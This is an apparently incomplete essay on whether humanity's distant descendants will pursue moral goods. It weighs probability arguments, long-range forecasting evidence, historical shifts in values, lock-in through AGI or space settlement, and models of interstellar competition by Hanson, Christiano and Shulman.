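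Thorstad's real targets are some of the claims that support longtermism, such as the hypothesis that existential risk is now 10% to 20% per century, will soon fall by four or five orders of magnitude, and will then stay low for a million years or more. Richard Yetter-Chappell, a philosopher whose arguments Thorstad criticizes, replied under the post that people reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible, so Thorstad can't simply treat his own starting probabilities as the default and require everyone else to do the arguing. Chappell also thinks Thorstad ignores model uncertainty in some of his confident judgments, such as those about whether humans could settle other star systems within two thousand years.

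Thorstad is clearly right about the carols, but that doesn't settle which other claims are like them. The claim that future agents will spend at least a tenth of their resources on happy lives is much less specific, because it is true in an enormous number of possible futures, with different governments, technologies and kinds of minds. By contrast, the claim that everyone will come to share Tyler John's exact tastes is narrow, and his credence of 10⁻⁸ in it seems fine. The forecaster can use the specificity reply only if her target is narrow too, and she needs some way to tell how narrow it is.

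### Counting possible values

A natural method is to count the possibilities and, if we have no reason to favour any of them, give each the same probability. This rule, the *principle of indifference*, gives the right answer for lottery tickets, but it can give almost any answer for our descendants' values.

If the forecaster divides probability equally among the goals that future agents might pursue, her answer depends on how she lists those goals, even when she has learned nothing new about our descendants. If she lists only moral goods and everything else, moral goods get 50%. If she lists moral goods, power, the agents' own pleasure, and making as many copies of themselves as possible, moral goods get 25%. If she lists a million goals and counts moral goods as one of them, they get one in a million. But she could also split moral goods into happy lives, knowledge, beauty and so on, and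 then split each of those into thousands of varieties, in which case moral goods might take up a large part of the list.

Measuring instead of counting doesn't solve the problem. Suppose all she knows is that the share of resources going to moral goods lies between one millionth and 1. Two ways of being indifferent seem reasonable. If she treats intervals of equal length as equally likely, the chance that the share is at least half is about 50%. If she treats each factor of ten as equally likely, so that a share between 1% and 10% is as probable as one between 10% and 100%, the chance is about 5%.

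Thornley has a good example of why the number of possibilities doesn't determine their probability. There are infinitely many ways for a six-sided die to land on 1, because someone might shout "1!" while it is in the air, or "2!", and so on. The probability is still 1/6, and betting that this die lands on 1 is clearly better than betting that a twenty-sided die does. The die's symmetry justifies the 1/6. We would need a similar symmetry among the values our descendants might have before we could get a probability by counting them.

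*Subjective probabilities should be sharp* recounts the philosopher Adam Elga's examples of cases with and without this kind of symmetry. We have almost no evidence about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, but odd and even are so alike that 50% is obviously about right. Now suppose a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Nothing here suggests a particular probability that the next object will be toothpaste, and many philosophers would give a range instead. Predicting our descendants' values is much more like the second case. A forecaster who gets one in a million by listing a million possible goals lacks the sort of support that the ticket-holder has, even though the arithmetic looks the same.

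### What if something draws agents to the target?

Suppose the ticket-holder is married to the man who runs the lottery. There are still 13,983,816 possible picks, but he might rig the draw in her favour. If the chance of that is only one in 100,000, and the rigging would certainly work, she is about 140 times more likely to win than any other player. Her chance of winning now depends mostly on how likely he is to rig the draw, rather than on the number of other tickets.

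The same reasoning applies to any narrow target, including a particular set of values. Let *q* be the credence that something draws future agents towards the target, and *c* the chance that they get there if it does. If nothing draws them, suppose they are equally likely to end up at any of *N* alternatives, of which the target is one. The probability that they reach the target is

p = qc + (1 − q)/N

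With *q* at 5%, *c* at 50% and *N* at one million, *p* is 0.025 + 0.00000095, or about 2.5%. The million alternatives contribute less than one part in 25,000 of this. Raising *N* to a trillion would lower *p* by less than one in a million. So even if we grant the forecaster that moral goods are only one of a million equally likely goals, she also needs a tiny *q* or a tiny *c* to get a tiny *p*.

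| Credence that something draws agents to the target (*q*) | Chance of arrival if so (*c*) | Probability of reaching the target, with a million alternatives (*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 1 in 40 |
| 5% | 1% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in a million | 50% | 1 in 670,000 |

This also shows where a 10% fallback might come from. An argument against moral goods might be flawed because it overlooks something that draws agents towards them. If one flaw in five is of this kind, and agents drawn towards moral goods reach them half the time, the fallback is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. The specificity reply works for an ordinary lottery ticket because even someone rigging the lottery would have no reason to favour that ticket.

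John's estimate has the same structure. His 10⁻⁸ corresponds to the term with *N* in it, and his draw is the truth of moral or theistic realism. He considers the draw very unlikely, but it still contributes 240 times as much as the 10⁻⁸. When MacAskill got him to consider a minority, he thought of another possible draw, towards agreement among well-informed hedonists. His pessimism seems to have depended a lot on which draws he had thought of.

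A critic can fairly ask where the 5% comes from, since it is easy to make up a draw towards any target. Thorstad calls this the naming game. The best-known example is the reply to Pascal's Wager, the argument that we should believe in God because he might reward believers infinitely. The reply is that we can just as easily name a god who punishes believers, or one who punishes all believers not called Carol. Thorstad thinks we can respond only by arguing about which of these hypotheses are more plausible, and surely he is right. If only one draw can win out, at most twenty can have a *q* of 5%, so a forecaster who gives 5% to the draw towards moral goods should be able to justify it.

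She has some reasons to expect agents to pursue moral goods. Many people already want to do what is best and try to find out what that is, and some philosophers think that enough reflection would lead most agents to the same answer. Nobody has comparable reasons to expect endless carols. These reasons don't establish a probability of 5%, but they make one in a million hard to defend. To keep *p* close to one in a million while accepting a *c* of 50%, she would have to be more than 99.999% sure that neither reflection, ordinary kindness, nor anything she hasn't thought of draws agents towards moral goods.

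A tiny *c* could be easier to defend. If competition reliably removes agents who spend resources on moral goods, then it may not matter much what draws them, and competition would be a known mechanism, like the lottery machine. But the forecaster would have to show that this mechanism is nearly inescapable, because even a 1% chance of escaping it leaves *p* at one in 2,000 when *q* is 5%.

An optimist can take this only so far. Thorstad warns that each appeal to a modest probability greatly lowers the overall probability, because the probabilities multiply. If a good future needed five independent things to go right, and we could give each at most a 5% chance, a credence of about one in 3.2 million would be justified.

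### How well do people forecast decades ahead?

Nobody can measure *q* or *c* directly, so it matters how reliable people's long-range probability estimates are. The best evidence covers 25 years. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) analyses forecasts that Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgment, collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated how likely various borders were to change through secession, war or agreement.

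Tetlock and his colleagues picked these subjects to give forecasters a fair chance of predicting well. Borders and nuclear arsenals change slowly, and the researchers left out countries like Iceland that nobody expected to build a bomb. They counted people as experts if the subject was a large part of their professional work. They scored each forecast by squaring the gap between the probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. For comparison, they also scored a simple rule that always forecasts the average rate of change. This rule had an unfair advantage because it used the rate that actually occurred.

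| Subject | Years ahead | Experts | Non-experts | Average-rate rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The nuclear experts did impressively well. Judging about one country a minute, they gave an average 25-year probability of 72% to the cases where a country did go nuclear and 9% to the cases where it didn't. Expertise on borders made no difference. Experts and non-experts both beat the simple rule, but only by a little at 25 years. So people can sometimes predict events decades ahead, but having studied a subject doesn't guarantee that they can.

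We can't learn much about tiny probabilities from the study. Forecasters had to choose from 0, 10%, 20% and so on, and to round down to zero anything closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of the forecasts were zero, and someone who thought an event had a 4% chance gave the same answer as someone who thought it had a one-in-a-million chance. Tetlock and colleagues say that they should have used a finer scale. Even a finer scale wouldn't have been enough to check a claim of one in a million, which would take millions of forecasts. They also point out that there was no nuclear war between 1997 and 2022, but because history happens only once, we will never know whether the annual risk was 5% or a billion times smaller.

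Forecasts of nuclear war show how a good record can mislead. In 1997 the nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the non-experts put it at 13%. No nuclear weapon was used in combat, so the experts scored better. If one had been, they would have scored worse, especially under a logarithmic scoring rule, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

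Suppose our forecaster lowers her probability that our descendants will pursue moral goods from 1% to one in a million. Under the same logarithmic rule, her score improves by about 0.01 if they ignore moral goods and worsens by about 9.2 if they pursue them. She should expect to gain from the change only if the real chance is below about one in 900.

Long periods also make it harder to justify claims that something will never happen. A 1% risk each year adds up to a 63% risk over a century, if the years are independent. Similarly, a civilization with a one-in-a-million chance per century of turning to moral goods would have a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 million years. It might turn away again, and lock-in could prevent it from turning at all. Forecasters tend to neglect this accumulation. Most of those in the study who gave an event at least a 10% chance over five years raised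 their estimates too little for the longer periods.

Tetlock and colleagues fitted a curve to their results and extended it. It suggests that forecasts about borders would become no better than always saying 50% a little after 50 years, while the nuclear experts' forecasts would still beat that after 100. The curve is based on only three time horizons, all from an unusually calm period, so I wouldn't put much weight on it.

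There is hardly any evidence about how accurate forecasts are over periods longer than a century. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, an article in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, reports no known data set of forecasts that look that far ahead. The record for shorter periods is mixed. The article cites a 2013 analysis which found that long-term forecasts did worse than random guesses. It also notes that in Tetlock's earlier research, expert accuracy fell towards chance over five years but stayed significantly above it.

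Old forecasts are also hard to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that many were too vague to judge, and that governments sometimes stop collecting the data needed to check others. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 was easy to check and only a few percent too high. Judges would have much more trouble checking a forecast that our descendants will pursue moral goods, because they would first have to agree on what is good.

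A million years is 40,000 times as long as the longest period in Tetlock's study. If our ability to forecast disappears long before then, it is hard to see how anyone could know, with only a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, that nothing will draw our descendants toward being good. This doesn't give us a reason to expect that they will be good. Forecasters who know little about a particular country can rely on how often countries in general have changed, but they have no such average for civilizations a million years old because nobody has watched even one reach that age.

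## What do past changes in values say about future ones?

We at least know how values have changed on Earth over the past few centuries. In 1700 slavery was common across much of the world, and hardly anyone had ever called for its abolition. Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop, was one of the earliest opponents on record. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and then pressured many other countries to end theirs. In 1888 Brazil became the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery.

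A forecaster in 1700 might have given one-in-a-million odds that nearly every government would outlaw slavery within 300 years. She could have cited thousands of years of slavery as evidence, but she would have been wrong. Her mistake shows that an ancient and almost universal practice can lose most of its defenders within a few generations, though it doesn't discredit every forecast of this kind.

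Besides slavery, Forethought lists civil rights, democracy, attitudes to women and sexual ethics as subjects on which prevailing views have improved in the last few hundred years. Even most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies, which would have looked bizarre 200 years ago. If views improved because people became wiser and better educated, we might expect further improvement. Forethought considers this argument from moral progress weak at best, and there are several reasons to agree.

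### Changes in the other direction

Factory farms didn't exist in 1900. People now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, according to Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare*. Forethought estimates that by 2025, over 70 billion of the animals slaughtered each year came from factory farms. That is a larger share than in Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed*, which estimates that roughly three quarters of land livestock live on factory farms. Both could be right, because most farmed chickens live only a few weeks and so make up more of the animals killed in a year than of those alive on any given day.

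Factory farming may have grown without anyone's values getting worse. People in 1900 may have cared just as little about chickens, but they lacked the drugs, cheap feed and heated sheds to keep billions of them indoors. If so, factory farming is weak evidence about how motives change and much stronger evidence about results, because the same indifference does far more harm with better technology. It counts more against the claim that the future will be good than against the claim that some future agents will care about moral goods.

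Whether other changes count as decline depends on who is judging. Total utilitarians, who want to maximize total well-being, have reason to regret that families got smaller. By Forethought's estimate, the United States would have over a billion people today if its fertility rate had never dropped below four children per woman. Most people wouldn't call smaller families a moral failure, though more might see one in the huge rise in imprisonment, which Forethought also mentions.

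Democracy has spread and then partly receded. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group that rates countries' political systems, counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. According to its *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), the level of democracy the average person lives under is back to where it was in 1978, and the world has lost almost all the gains of a wave of democratization that began in Portugal in 1974. The University of Technology Sydney's *New study shows global democracy hasn't been this bad since 1978* (2026) reports that about six billion people, or 74% of the world's population, live under autocracies.

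Our World in Data is less gloomy. It finds that the size of the decline depends on the measure, that the world remains much more democratic than half a century ago, and that earlier declines, in the 1930s and again in the 1960s and 1970s, were followed by recoveries. V-Dem's figure for the average person may look worse because a few very populous countries can lower it a lot without changing a count of countries much. Both sources show that democracy hasn't risen steadily, and someone who extrapolated from the 1930s or the 1990s would have been badly wrong.

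### What do people say they value?

Laws and institutions can change without people's values changing, so it helps to ask people directly. Since 1981, World Values Survey researchers have questioned adults in more than 100 countries over seven rounds, with a new representative sample each time. They place each country on two scales. One, from traditional to secular values, measures how much religious doctrine matters. The other, from survival to self-expression values, measures how free people are to plan their own lives.

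According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), countries have kept remarkably stable positions relative to one another even as their values have changed. As populations become richer and better educated, live longer and have fewer children, later generations become more secular and more self-expressive. The organisation concludes that humanity as a whole is in the middle of "an emancipatory moral progression".

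The same surveys also show that countries' values have diverged. Forty of the questions about values appeared in all seven rounds between 1981 and 2022, and 406,185 people responded from the 76 countries that took part at least twice. The spread of the countries' average answers tended to grow over time for 27 of the 40 questions. It grew by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% for whether children should learn obedience.

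The countries that took part changed from round to round, which could create a false trend. But among 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, the gaps also widened between the first two decades. After that the widening slowed or stopped.

| Question | Place | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is obedience an important quality in children? (share naming it) | Australia | 39% | 18% |
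| | Pakistan | 32% | 49% |
| How justifiable is homosexuality? (average, from 0 to 1) | Canada | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| | Hong Kong | 0.29 | 0.44 |

Canada and Hong Kong show that values can become more liberal and still diverge. Both became more tolerant, but Canada changed faster, so the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30. Australia and Pakistan moved in opposite directions on obedience, and the gap between them grew from 7 to 31 percentage points. On the questions that divided countries most, average answers became more liberal in Europe, Oceania and the Americas but stayed about the same in Asia and Africa, where most people live. Meanwhile, neighbouring countries became more alike.

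The surveys are better evidence that values will change than that people will come to agree. If values had been converging, we could at least have asked whether they were converging on something good. Instead they diverged for forty years, which makes it harder to assume that everyone is moving toward the same values at different speeds, though it doesn't rule that out.

### A forecast from the generations

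Christian Welzel, a political scientist and former president of the World Values Survey Association, uses the liberal trend to forecast the spread of democracy. In *Why the Future Is Democratic* (2021), he argues that people form their basic values when young and mostly keep them, so "emancipative" values, which favour free choice and equal opportunity over deference, spread as older generations die. Autocracies then fit their populations less and less well, which makes a transition to democracy more likely. Welzel doesn't think this guarantees a transition in any particular country. He accepts that rulers can slow the process with nationalism and religion, but doesn't think they can stop it.

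He puts little weight on support for democracy as such, because people who say they support democracy may understand it as obedience to their rulers. Support stayed at about 75% worldwide over roughly two decades, falling in 15 countries and rising in 27.

A reply in the same journal, *Why the Future Cannot Be Predicted* (2022), rejects the idea that we can predict the future from opinion surveys. Its *Online Appendix* (2022) looks at 29 countries that were not fully free in 1995 and have at least 15 years of surveys. Emancipative values would need to rise in these countries to produce new democracies. Their average score for these values barely moved, from 0.35 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Colombia rose from 0.29 to 0.43, but Bangladesh fell from 0.38 to 0.30.

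Welzel's own charts show a rise in these countries because he estimates scores for years without surveys. According to the appendix, he treats every difference between old and young as a lasting difference between generations, then adds an increase for each year. If that is right, his method would produce a rising trend from any data, so we can't use the trend as evidence that values will keep rising.

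The appendix also reports what happened after 2013 in countries whose political systems didn't match their people's values. Of the 37 countries that Welzel's index implied would become more democratic, seven did, 21 stayed the same and nine became less democratic. Of the 40 that it implied would become less democratic, 13 did. Overall, the index accounted for about 1% of the variation in how countries changed.

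Seven years is a short time to test a theory about generations, and Welzel maintained in *Why the Future Is (Still) Democratic* that the underlying shift continues. He may be right, but a forecast that takes several generations to check can't yet justify near-certainty about even the next century.

### Would we approve of any trend that produced us?

A deeper problem with calling the liberal trend progress, as Forethought points out, is that our values come from the same process we are judging, so it's not surprising that we prefer modern values to older ones. If history had gone differently, people would probably see the resulting values as progress instead.

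Our approval of a past trend in values is weak evidence that the trend was a real improvement if we would probably approve of it even if values had merely drifted. Suppose there is a 95% chance that we would approve of the trend if it were a real improvement, and a 90% chance if it were only drift. By Bayes' rule, our approval then raises the odds of real improvement by only about 6%.

Some evidence of progress still has value. Enslaved people objected to slavery long before abolition became the prevailing view, so their judgment wasn't a product of that view. A preference for the values people grew up with also can't explain why many condemn practices of their own society, such as factory farming. And if a forecaster's standard is her own present values, the trend has been an improvement by that standard, whatever caused it, but she would still need a reason to expect it to continue.

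Whether the trend toward liberal values will continue depends on what caused it, and Forethought offers several explanations under which it might not. The first is that the trend was an accident. If Germany had won the Second World War, or the Soviet Union the Cold War, modern values might be much more authoritarian. Welzel reports that since 1960, cultural region has accounted for about 70% of the differences between countries in how democratic they are. This is roughly what we would expect if liberal values had spread from a single part of the world, though Welzel thinks other regions will also adopt them as they develop.

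Another explanation is that liberal societies do better economically once they industrialize. If so, the trend might stop or reverse if machines did all the work and people's labour lost its economic value. But wealth alone can't explain how values change. Income per person in both Canada and Hong Kong roughly doubled between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to $50,000, yet their views on homosexuality grew further apart.

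People may also have changed their views to fit in. In 1890 the president of the Mormon Church, under intense pressure from the US government, announced a divine revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Such pressure can spread good values or bad ones, depending on who applies it. It also seems to have limits, since countries' values diverged over four decades even as globalization gave them more reason to conform.

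### Those who can't speak for themselves

Even a reliable cause of progress might help only some of those who need it. Forethought argues that society made great progress against discrimination and cruelty because the victims organised, protested and went on strike. Chickens can't do this, and neither can people who don't yet exist, though on many moral views it matters whether we create them. Even if it is wrong to keep digital minds in servitude, future agents may be able to design them never to complain about it, and perhaps even to enjoy it.

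Sympathy sometimes wins protection for beings that can't campaign for themselves. Britain, for example, passed a law against the cruel treatment of cattle in 1822. But laws like this didn't prevent factory farming, and campaigners for animals have so far had much less success than campaigners for most groups of people. If most beings in the far future are designed, the more encouraging parts of history may be a poor guide to how they will be treated.

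### How many observations is that?

The end of slavery, the extension of civil rights, votes for women and the spread of democracy may be closer to one observation than to four, because they overlapped heavily in time, often involved the same countries, and drew on many of the same ideas. If so, they are much weaker evidence about future changes in values than four independent cases would be.

Under an optimistic hypothesis, each large change in values has a 90% chance of being an improvement, and under a second hypothesis the chance is 50%. Each independent improvement multiplies the odds in favour of the optimistic hypothesis by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and each decline divides them by five. If a forecaster starts at even odds, four improvements raise them to about 10.5 to 1, but one decline lowers them to about 2 to 1. She would need eight improvements and no declines to be 99% confident in the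 optimistic hypothesis. Even then, she could be only about 90% confident that the next large change will be an improvement.

Pessimists face the same difficulty if they infer that our descendants will badly mistreat some large group because every society so far has done so. Those societies learned from, traded with and conquered one another, so they aren't independent examples. They also had far less technology than our descendants may have, so extending the pattern by a million years requires some argument that technology won't break it. Our forecaster in 1700 relied on the same sort of pattern.

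History gives even less support to the idea that values will stay as they are. Suppose the values that guide civilization have a fixed chance of changing lastingly each century. To be 99% confident that they won't do so in a million years (10,000 centuries), we would have to put that chance at no more than about one in a million per century. Values have changed a lot in the last three centuries, and even three centuries without any change couldn't establish a rate that low.

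Values could also reverse direction many times in a million years. If they kept alternating between improvement and decline, a forecaster who knew our descendants' exact values in the year 3000 might know very little about their values in the year 1,000,000. She can avoid this problem only if something stops values from changing.

### What if values become fixed?

If lock-in happens this century, the values of the far future depend on events that some people now alive will see. A few centuries of history are much more relevant to forecasting the next few decades than the next million years. Tetlock and colleagues also found that forecasters have had some success over decades, though no previous event was much like the ones that might cause lock-in.

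Lock-in could result from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any intellectual work people can. A ruler or a group of governments might set up AGI systems to enforce a constitution, or the systems might establish their own institutions. Human rulers die and their successors want different things, but digital agents can copy themselves exactly, store backups in many places, and compare themselves with the originals to check that their goals haven't changed. Forethought cites an argument by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman that such a system could maintain a constitution indefinitely.

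Space settlement could have a similar effect. If a group can hold a star system against much stronger attackers, then whoever settles it first may keep it forever. Forethought thinks this is plausible because stars are far apart, targets are hard to hit across light years, and defenders could surround themselves with dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers want. Each set of values would then keep the share of space that its holders first settled.

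The important decisions could be made before AGI or space settlement. For example, a dictator might take power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and still be in charge when AGI arrives.

History mostly supports doubts like Mogensen's about whether such changes would last. Every empire whose rulers expected it to last forever has either fallen or changed beyond recognition. Forethought replies that AGI would remove some of the main reasons regimes fall, and it considers lock-in this century reasonably likely.

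The reply is reasonable but leaves gaps. Even a perfectly copied constitution doesn't specify how to apply it to situations its writers never imagined, so its effects might drift. The systems that enforce it might have had the wrong goals from the start. Nobody has attacked or defended a star system, so the claim that defenders would win rests on physics and guesswork. Competition between groups might also wear away values that a single ruler could have kept.

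Suppose, though, that our forecaster accepts a 30% chance of lock-in this century. If there is a 10% chance that the locked-in values favour moral goods, then moral goods have at least a 3% chance overall. To keep her total at one in a million, she would have to lower that 10% to about three in a million or less. That means being about 99.9997% sure which kinds of values will lose a political struggle within the next 75 years or so, and similarly sure about what happens if there is no lock-in. Lock-in could justify near-certainty only for someone who already knew which values had been locked in.

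A single constitution enforced everywhere would make everything depend on one set of values, whereas groups that each held part of space forever would be more like the 10,000 settlements in the earlier example.

Even if we knew that values would persist, we still wouldn't know which values they would be. Forethought imagines a dictator whose rule is perfectly stable. His society could be anything from the worst possible to the best, depending on what he wants. He might discover what is good and not care, or refuse to find out in case the knowledge changed what he wanted.

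A forecaster therefore has to ask who is likely to hold power when values become fixed. Forethought says that whether democracy survives in today's most powerful countries could matter indefinitely, and the V-Dem Institute reports that the United States has lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. But even if democracies decided which values to lock in, they might neglect those without a vote, such as animals, which most democracies allow to be kept in factory farms.

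## Will competition remove agents who pursue moral goods?

If nobody makes civilization's values permanent, groups that want different things may compete for millions of years. Suppose two groups start out equal, and one puts everything into growth while the other spends a little on making people happy. If that spending leaves the second group 1% smaller each generation than it would otherwise have been, it will still be about 90% as large as its rival after ten generations, but only about 1/23,000 as large after 1,000.

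No other argument gives forecasters a better reason than the argument from competition to be nearly certain that future agents won't pursue moral goods. Forecasters who use it don't have to guess what our descendants will think about ethics. They can accept that reflection and kindness lead many agents to pursue moral goods, as long as competition later removes those agents.

### Descendants who want only descendants

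Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, gives a general version of the argument in *On Evolved Values* (2021). Evolution selects creatures that do whatever leaves them the most descendants in the long run. Humans inherited a jumble of habits and desires that served this purpose where our ancestors lived, and we understand most of them poorly. Hanson expects further evolution to replace the jumble with something simpler. When the environment keeps changing, an agent that knows it wants more descendants can work out how to get them, whereas inherited urges may lead it to act in ways that leave fewer. He concludes that our distant descendants, biological or artificial, will probably know that they simply value having more descendants. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows.

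Laws wouldn't necessarily stop competition from removing agents who pursue moral goods. If a world government decides who may reproduce, selection will favour people who are good at gaining its approval. Kindness that leaves people with fewer descendants also becomes rarer over time. If someone has fewer descendants because she built a useful bridge, the world gains the bridge, but fewer people in later generations will be inclined to build them.

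The only way out Hanson sees is to stop evolution or slow it drastically, which would take a strong government over all of civilization. He doesn't recommend this, because he fears that such a civilization would slowly rot. But he later added that there may be many stable outcomes, and that in some of them the agents who reproduce most may also serve other values. For example, people who enjoy their lives might work harder and raise more children. He warns that such an outcome might be hard to maintain. Still, a world of agents who want only descendants could contain a lot of happiness.

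### A race to the stars

Hanson modelled one such competition in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). Colonists travel between "oases", resource-rich places such as stars. Each colony grows for a while and then launches "seeds", craft that found new colonies. The colonists have varied values and act on them, nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, and the process lasts long enough that only the fastest colonists remain at the front.

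Let R be the resources a colony has at launch, after paying for its launch site. Let C be the cost of each seed, and A the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the journey. Each colony can then expect to deliver this many seeds to the next stop:

G = R / (C × A)

If colonists at the front could keep G above 1, they would have resources to spare. Some of them could use the surplus to leave earlier or fly further, and they would become the new front. This continues until G falls to 1, when an average of only one of the seeds a colony launches survives to found another colony. Colonists at the front then have nothing left for moral goods, or for anything except speed. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

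In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson estimated at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. That is a minimum, and some of the assumptions concern details that don't matter here, such as how often seeds break down. But the estimate doesn't support 99% confidence in his predictions.

The model also mainly describes the front of the wave, and most of the settled universe will eventually lie far behind it. Hanson notes that a colony can leave a few people behind after launching its seeds, which takes so few resources that selection works against it only weakly. Those people could develop the resources that the first colonists left and spread to abandoned oases nearby. Hanson assumes that conquering even a moderately developed oasis takes more resources than the oasis is worth, so they would also be hard to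 dislodge. He thinks the strategies of those who stay put could be "somewhat arbitrary". So even if everyone at the front cares only about speed, we can't infer that everyone behind it does.

The length of each journey also affects how much selection can occur. *Space races*, an analysis of how fast a civilization could settle the universe, points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection acts over many generations. Probes that fly very long distances would go through far fewer. Crossing a billion light-years takes 100 million generations in hops of ten light-years, but only 1,000 in hops of a million light-years.

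### Can altruists wait?

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied to this kind of pessimism in 2013. He argued that anyone who cares about the distant future has the same reasons to survive, gather resources and defend herself, whatever she wants that future to be like. If she wants a universe full of happy people and her rival wants one full of copies of himself, she will first expand as fast as he does, or join with others to stop him from taking everything, and make people happy later.

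In the example of the two groups, the generous group could spend nothing on happiness for 1,000 generations and then spend everything on it. By then, it would be as large as its rival, and about 23,000 times as large as if it had been generous all along.

History doesn't look much like this, and Christiano offers two explanations. One is that animals rarely reason backwards from distant goals. They follow urges, so the animals that spread were those whose urges happened to make them spread. The other is that, similarly, organisations that value expansion for its own sake find it easier to expand than those that want it only as a means to something else.

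The other explanation is that people are bad at passing on their values. Parents can't choose what their children will care about. A charitable foundation can grow only by hiring, and its new staff gradually pull it back towards the values of the population it hires from. Machine intelligence could remove both obstacles, if machines can plan over very long periods and their makers can specify what the next generation of machines will want.

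Once each generation can shape the next, the people who care most about the future will shape it most. Patient investors end up richer than impatient ones, and people who care what government looks like in 100 years will use their influence to shape that rather than to win today. Christiano concludes that natural selection favours patience rather than selfishness. Most people's selfish wishes concern the near term and so will lose influence, while what people want for the distant future seems to him very similar to their stated moral views. He guesses that, by his own standards, a future shaped by humanity's combined long-term wishes would be perhaps 10 times worse than one shaped by his values alone, but probably not 1,000 times worse.

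A critic pointed out that, for this to happen, people have to build machines with stable goals before much more evolution takes place and make those goals altruistic, and the machines have to survive against rivals with messier but possibly more efficient designs. Christiano agreed that values could change in important ways during the transition to machine intelligence. He expected people to manage it, but said he meant a probability above 50%, not one of 90%.

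An altruist who waits also needs a reason to stop waiting. If she could always do more good by growing for another generation, she would never make anybody happy.

### Eudaimonians and Locusts

In 2012, Carl Shulman, who also studies the long-term future, described a race that does have an end. Two neighbouring civilizations start settling an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would spread almost exactly as fast, because they can behave like Locusts until they get to the most distant galaxies they can reach, and only then start creating those happy lives.

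Both civilizations would send out self-replicating spacecraft, which build copies of themselves from material they find at each stop. Each probe already has to carry an AI system, star maps and a huge store of technical knowledge. Adding an instruction to create welfare later, or just to obey orders that arrive later, might increase the data by one part in a billion. Since the data make up very little of a probe's mass, this might slow the probe by only one part in a trillion. After the Locusts had traveled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light-years behind, and chance events such as hitting a meteorite would matter far more.

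These numbers are guesses, but they could be badly wrong without changing the result. If the instruction slowed probes by one part in a million, the Eudaimonians would still be only 10,000 light-years behind after 10 billion light-years, much less than the width of our galaxy.

The reachable universe is finite because space is expanding and carries distant galaxies away from us, so probes can reach only those within some billions of light-years. This matters because if unclaimed stars went on forever, even a one-in-a-trillion speed handicap would eventually be ruinous. After a trillion trillion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light-years behind, and the Locusts could surround them. The Eudaimonians can also use the limit to decide when to stop racing, because burning a star to go faster is pointless once there is almost nowhere left to go.

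The table shows how a small handicap in each generation adds up. It gives the size of a group with a handicap relative to a group that started at the same size without one.

| Cost per generation | After 10 generations | After 1,000 | After 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 10⁴³⁶ |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 90% | 1 in 22,000 |
| One part in a trillion | Over 99.999% | Over 99.999% | Over 99.999% |

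Hanson's pessimism fits the top row of the table, and Shulman's reply would move the Eudaimonians to the bottom row. The table also applies to copying errors. Suppose carrying the instruction puts a probe at no disadvantage, but in each generation one probe in 10,000 loses it, and nothing restores it. After 100,000 generations, only one probe in 22,000 would still have it. Natural selection would remove probes with bad engines, because they wouldn't arrive, but it wouldn't remove probes that had lost an instruction they don't use until the race is over.

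Shulman replies that the same error-checking that could make lock-in possible would make lasting changes many orders of magnitude rarer than they are in living things. That seems right for stored data, but less clearly so for minds that learn and redesign themselves.

Critics of the comparison also suggested that the Eudaimonians might need all their resources to defend the systems they settle. Shulman replied that stars are very far apart, and that settlers who were worried about attack could use their resources quickly. Critics also suggested that happy people might start competing again after the race, setting off further evolution with unpredictable results.

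One critic doubted that anyone would launch such probes, since the launcher would gain nothing from making distant strangers happy. Shulman thought that launching even the first probes would take an enormous effort, and that spreading Locusts would inspire few people to make it. Probes that later build something could at least offer their sponsors defence, knowledge, or things they value. The critic answered that sponsors might value private paradises in which other minds suffer, so we can't assume that what they fund will be good. This objection seems sound, though it concerns what people want at the start, not what competition does to them afterwards.

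### Patient people with other aims

Even if patience wins, patient people may not be kind. Neil Crawford makes this objection to Christiano in *Should we expect the future to be good?* (2024), a paper for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent extreme suffering. He finds three premises in Christiano's argument:

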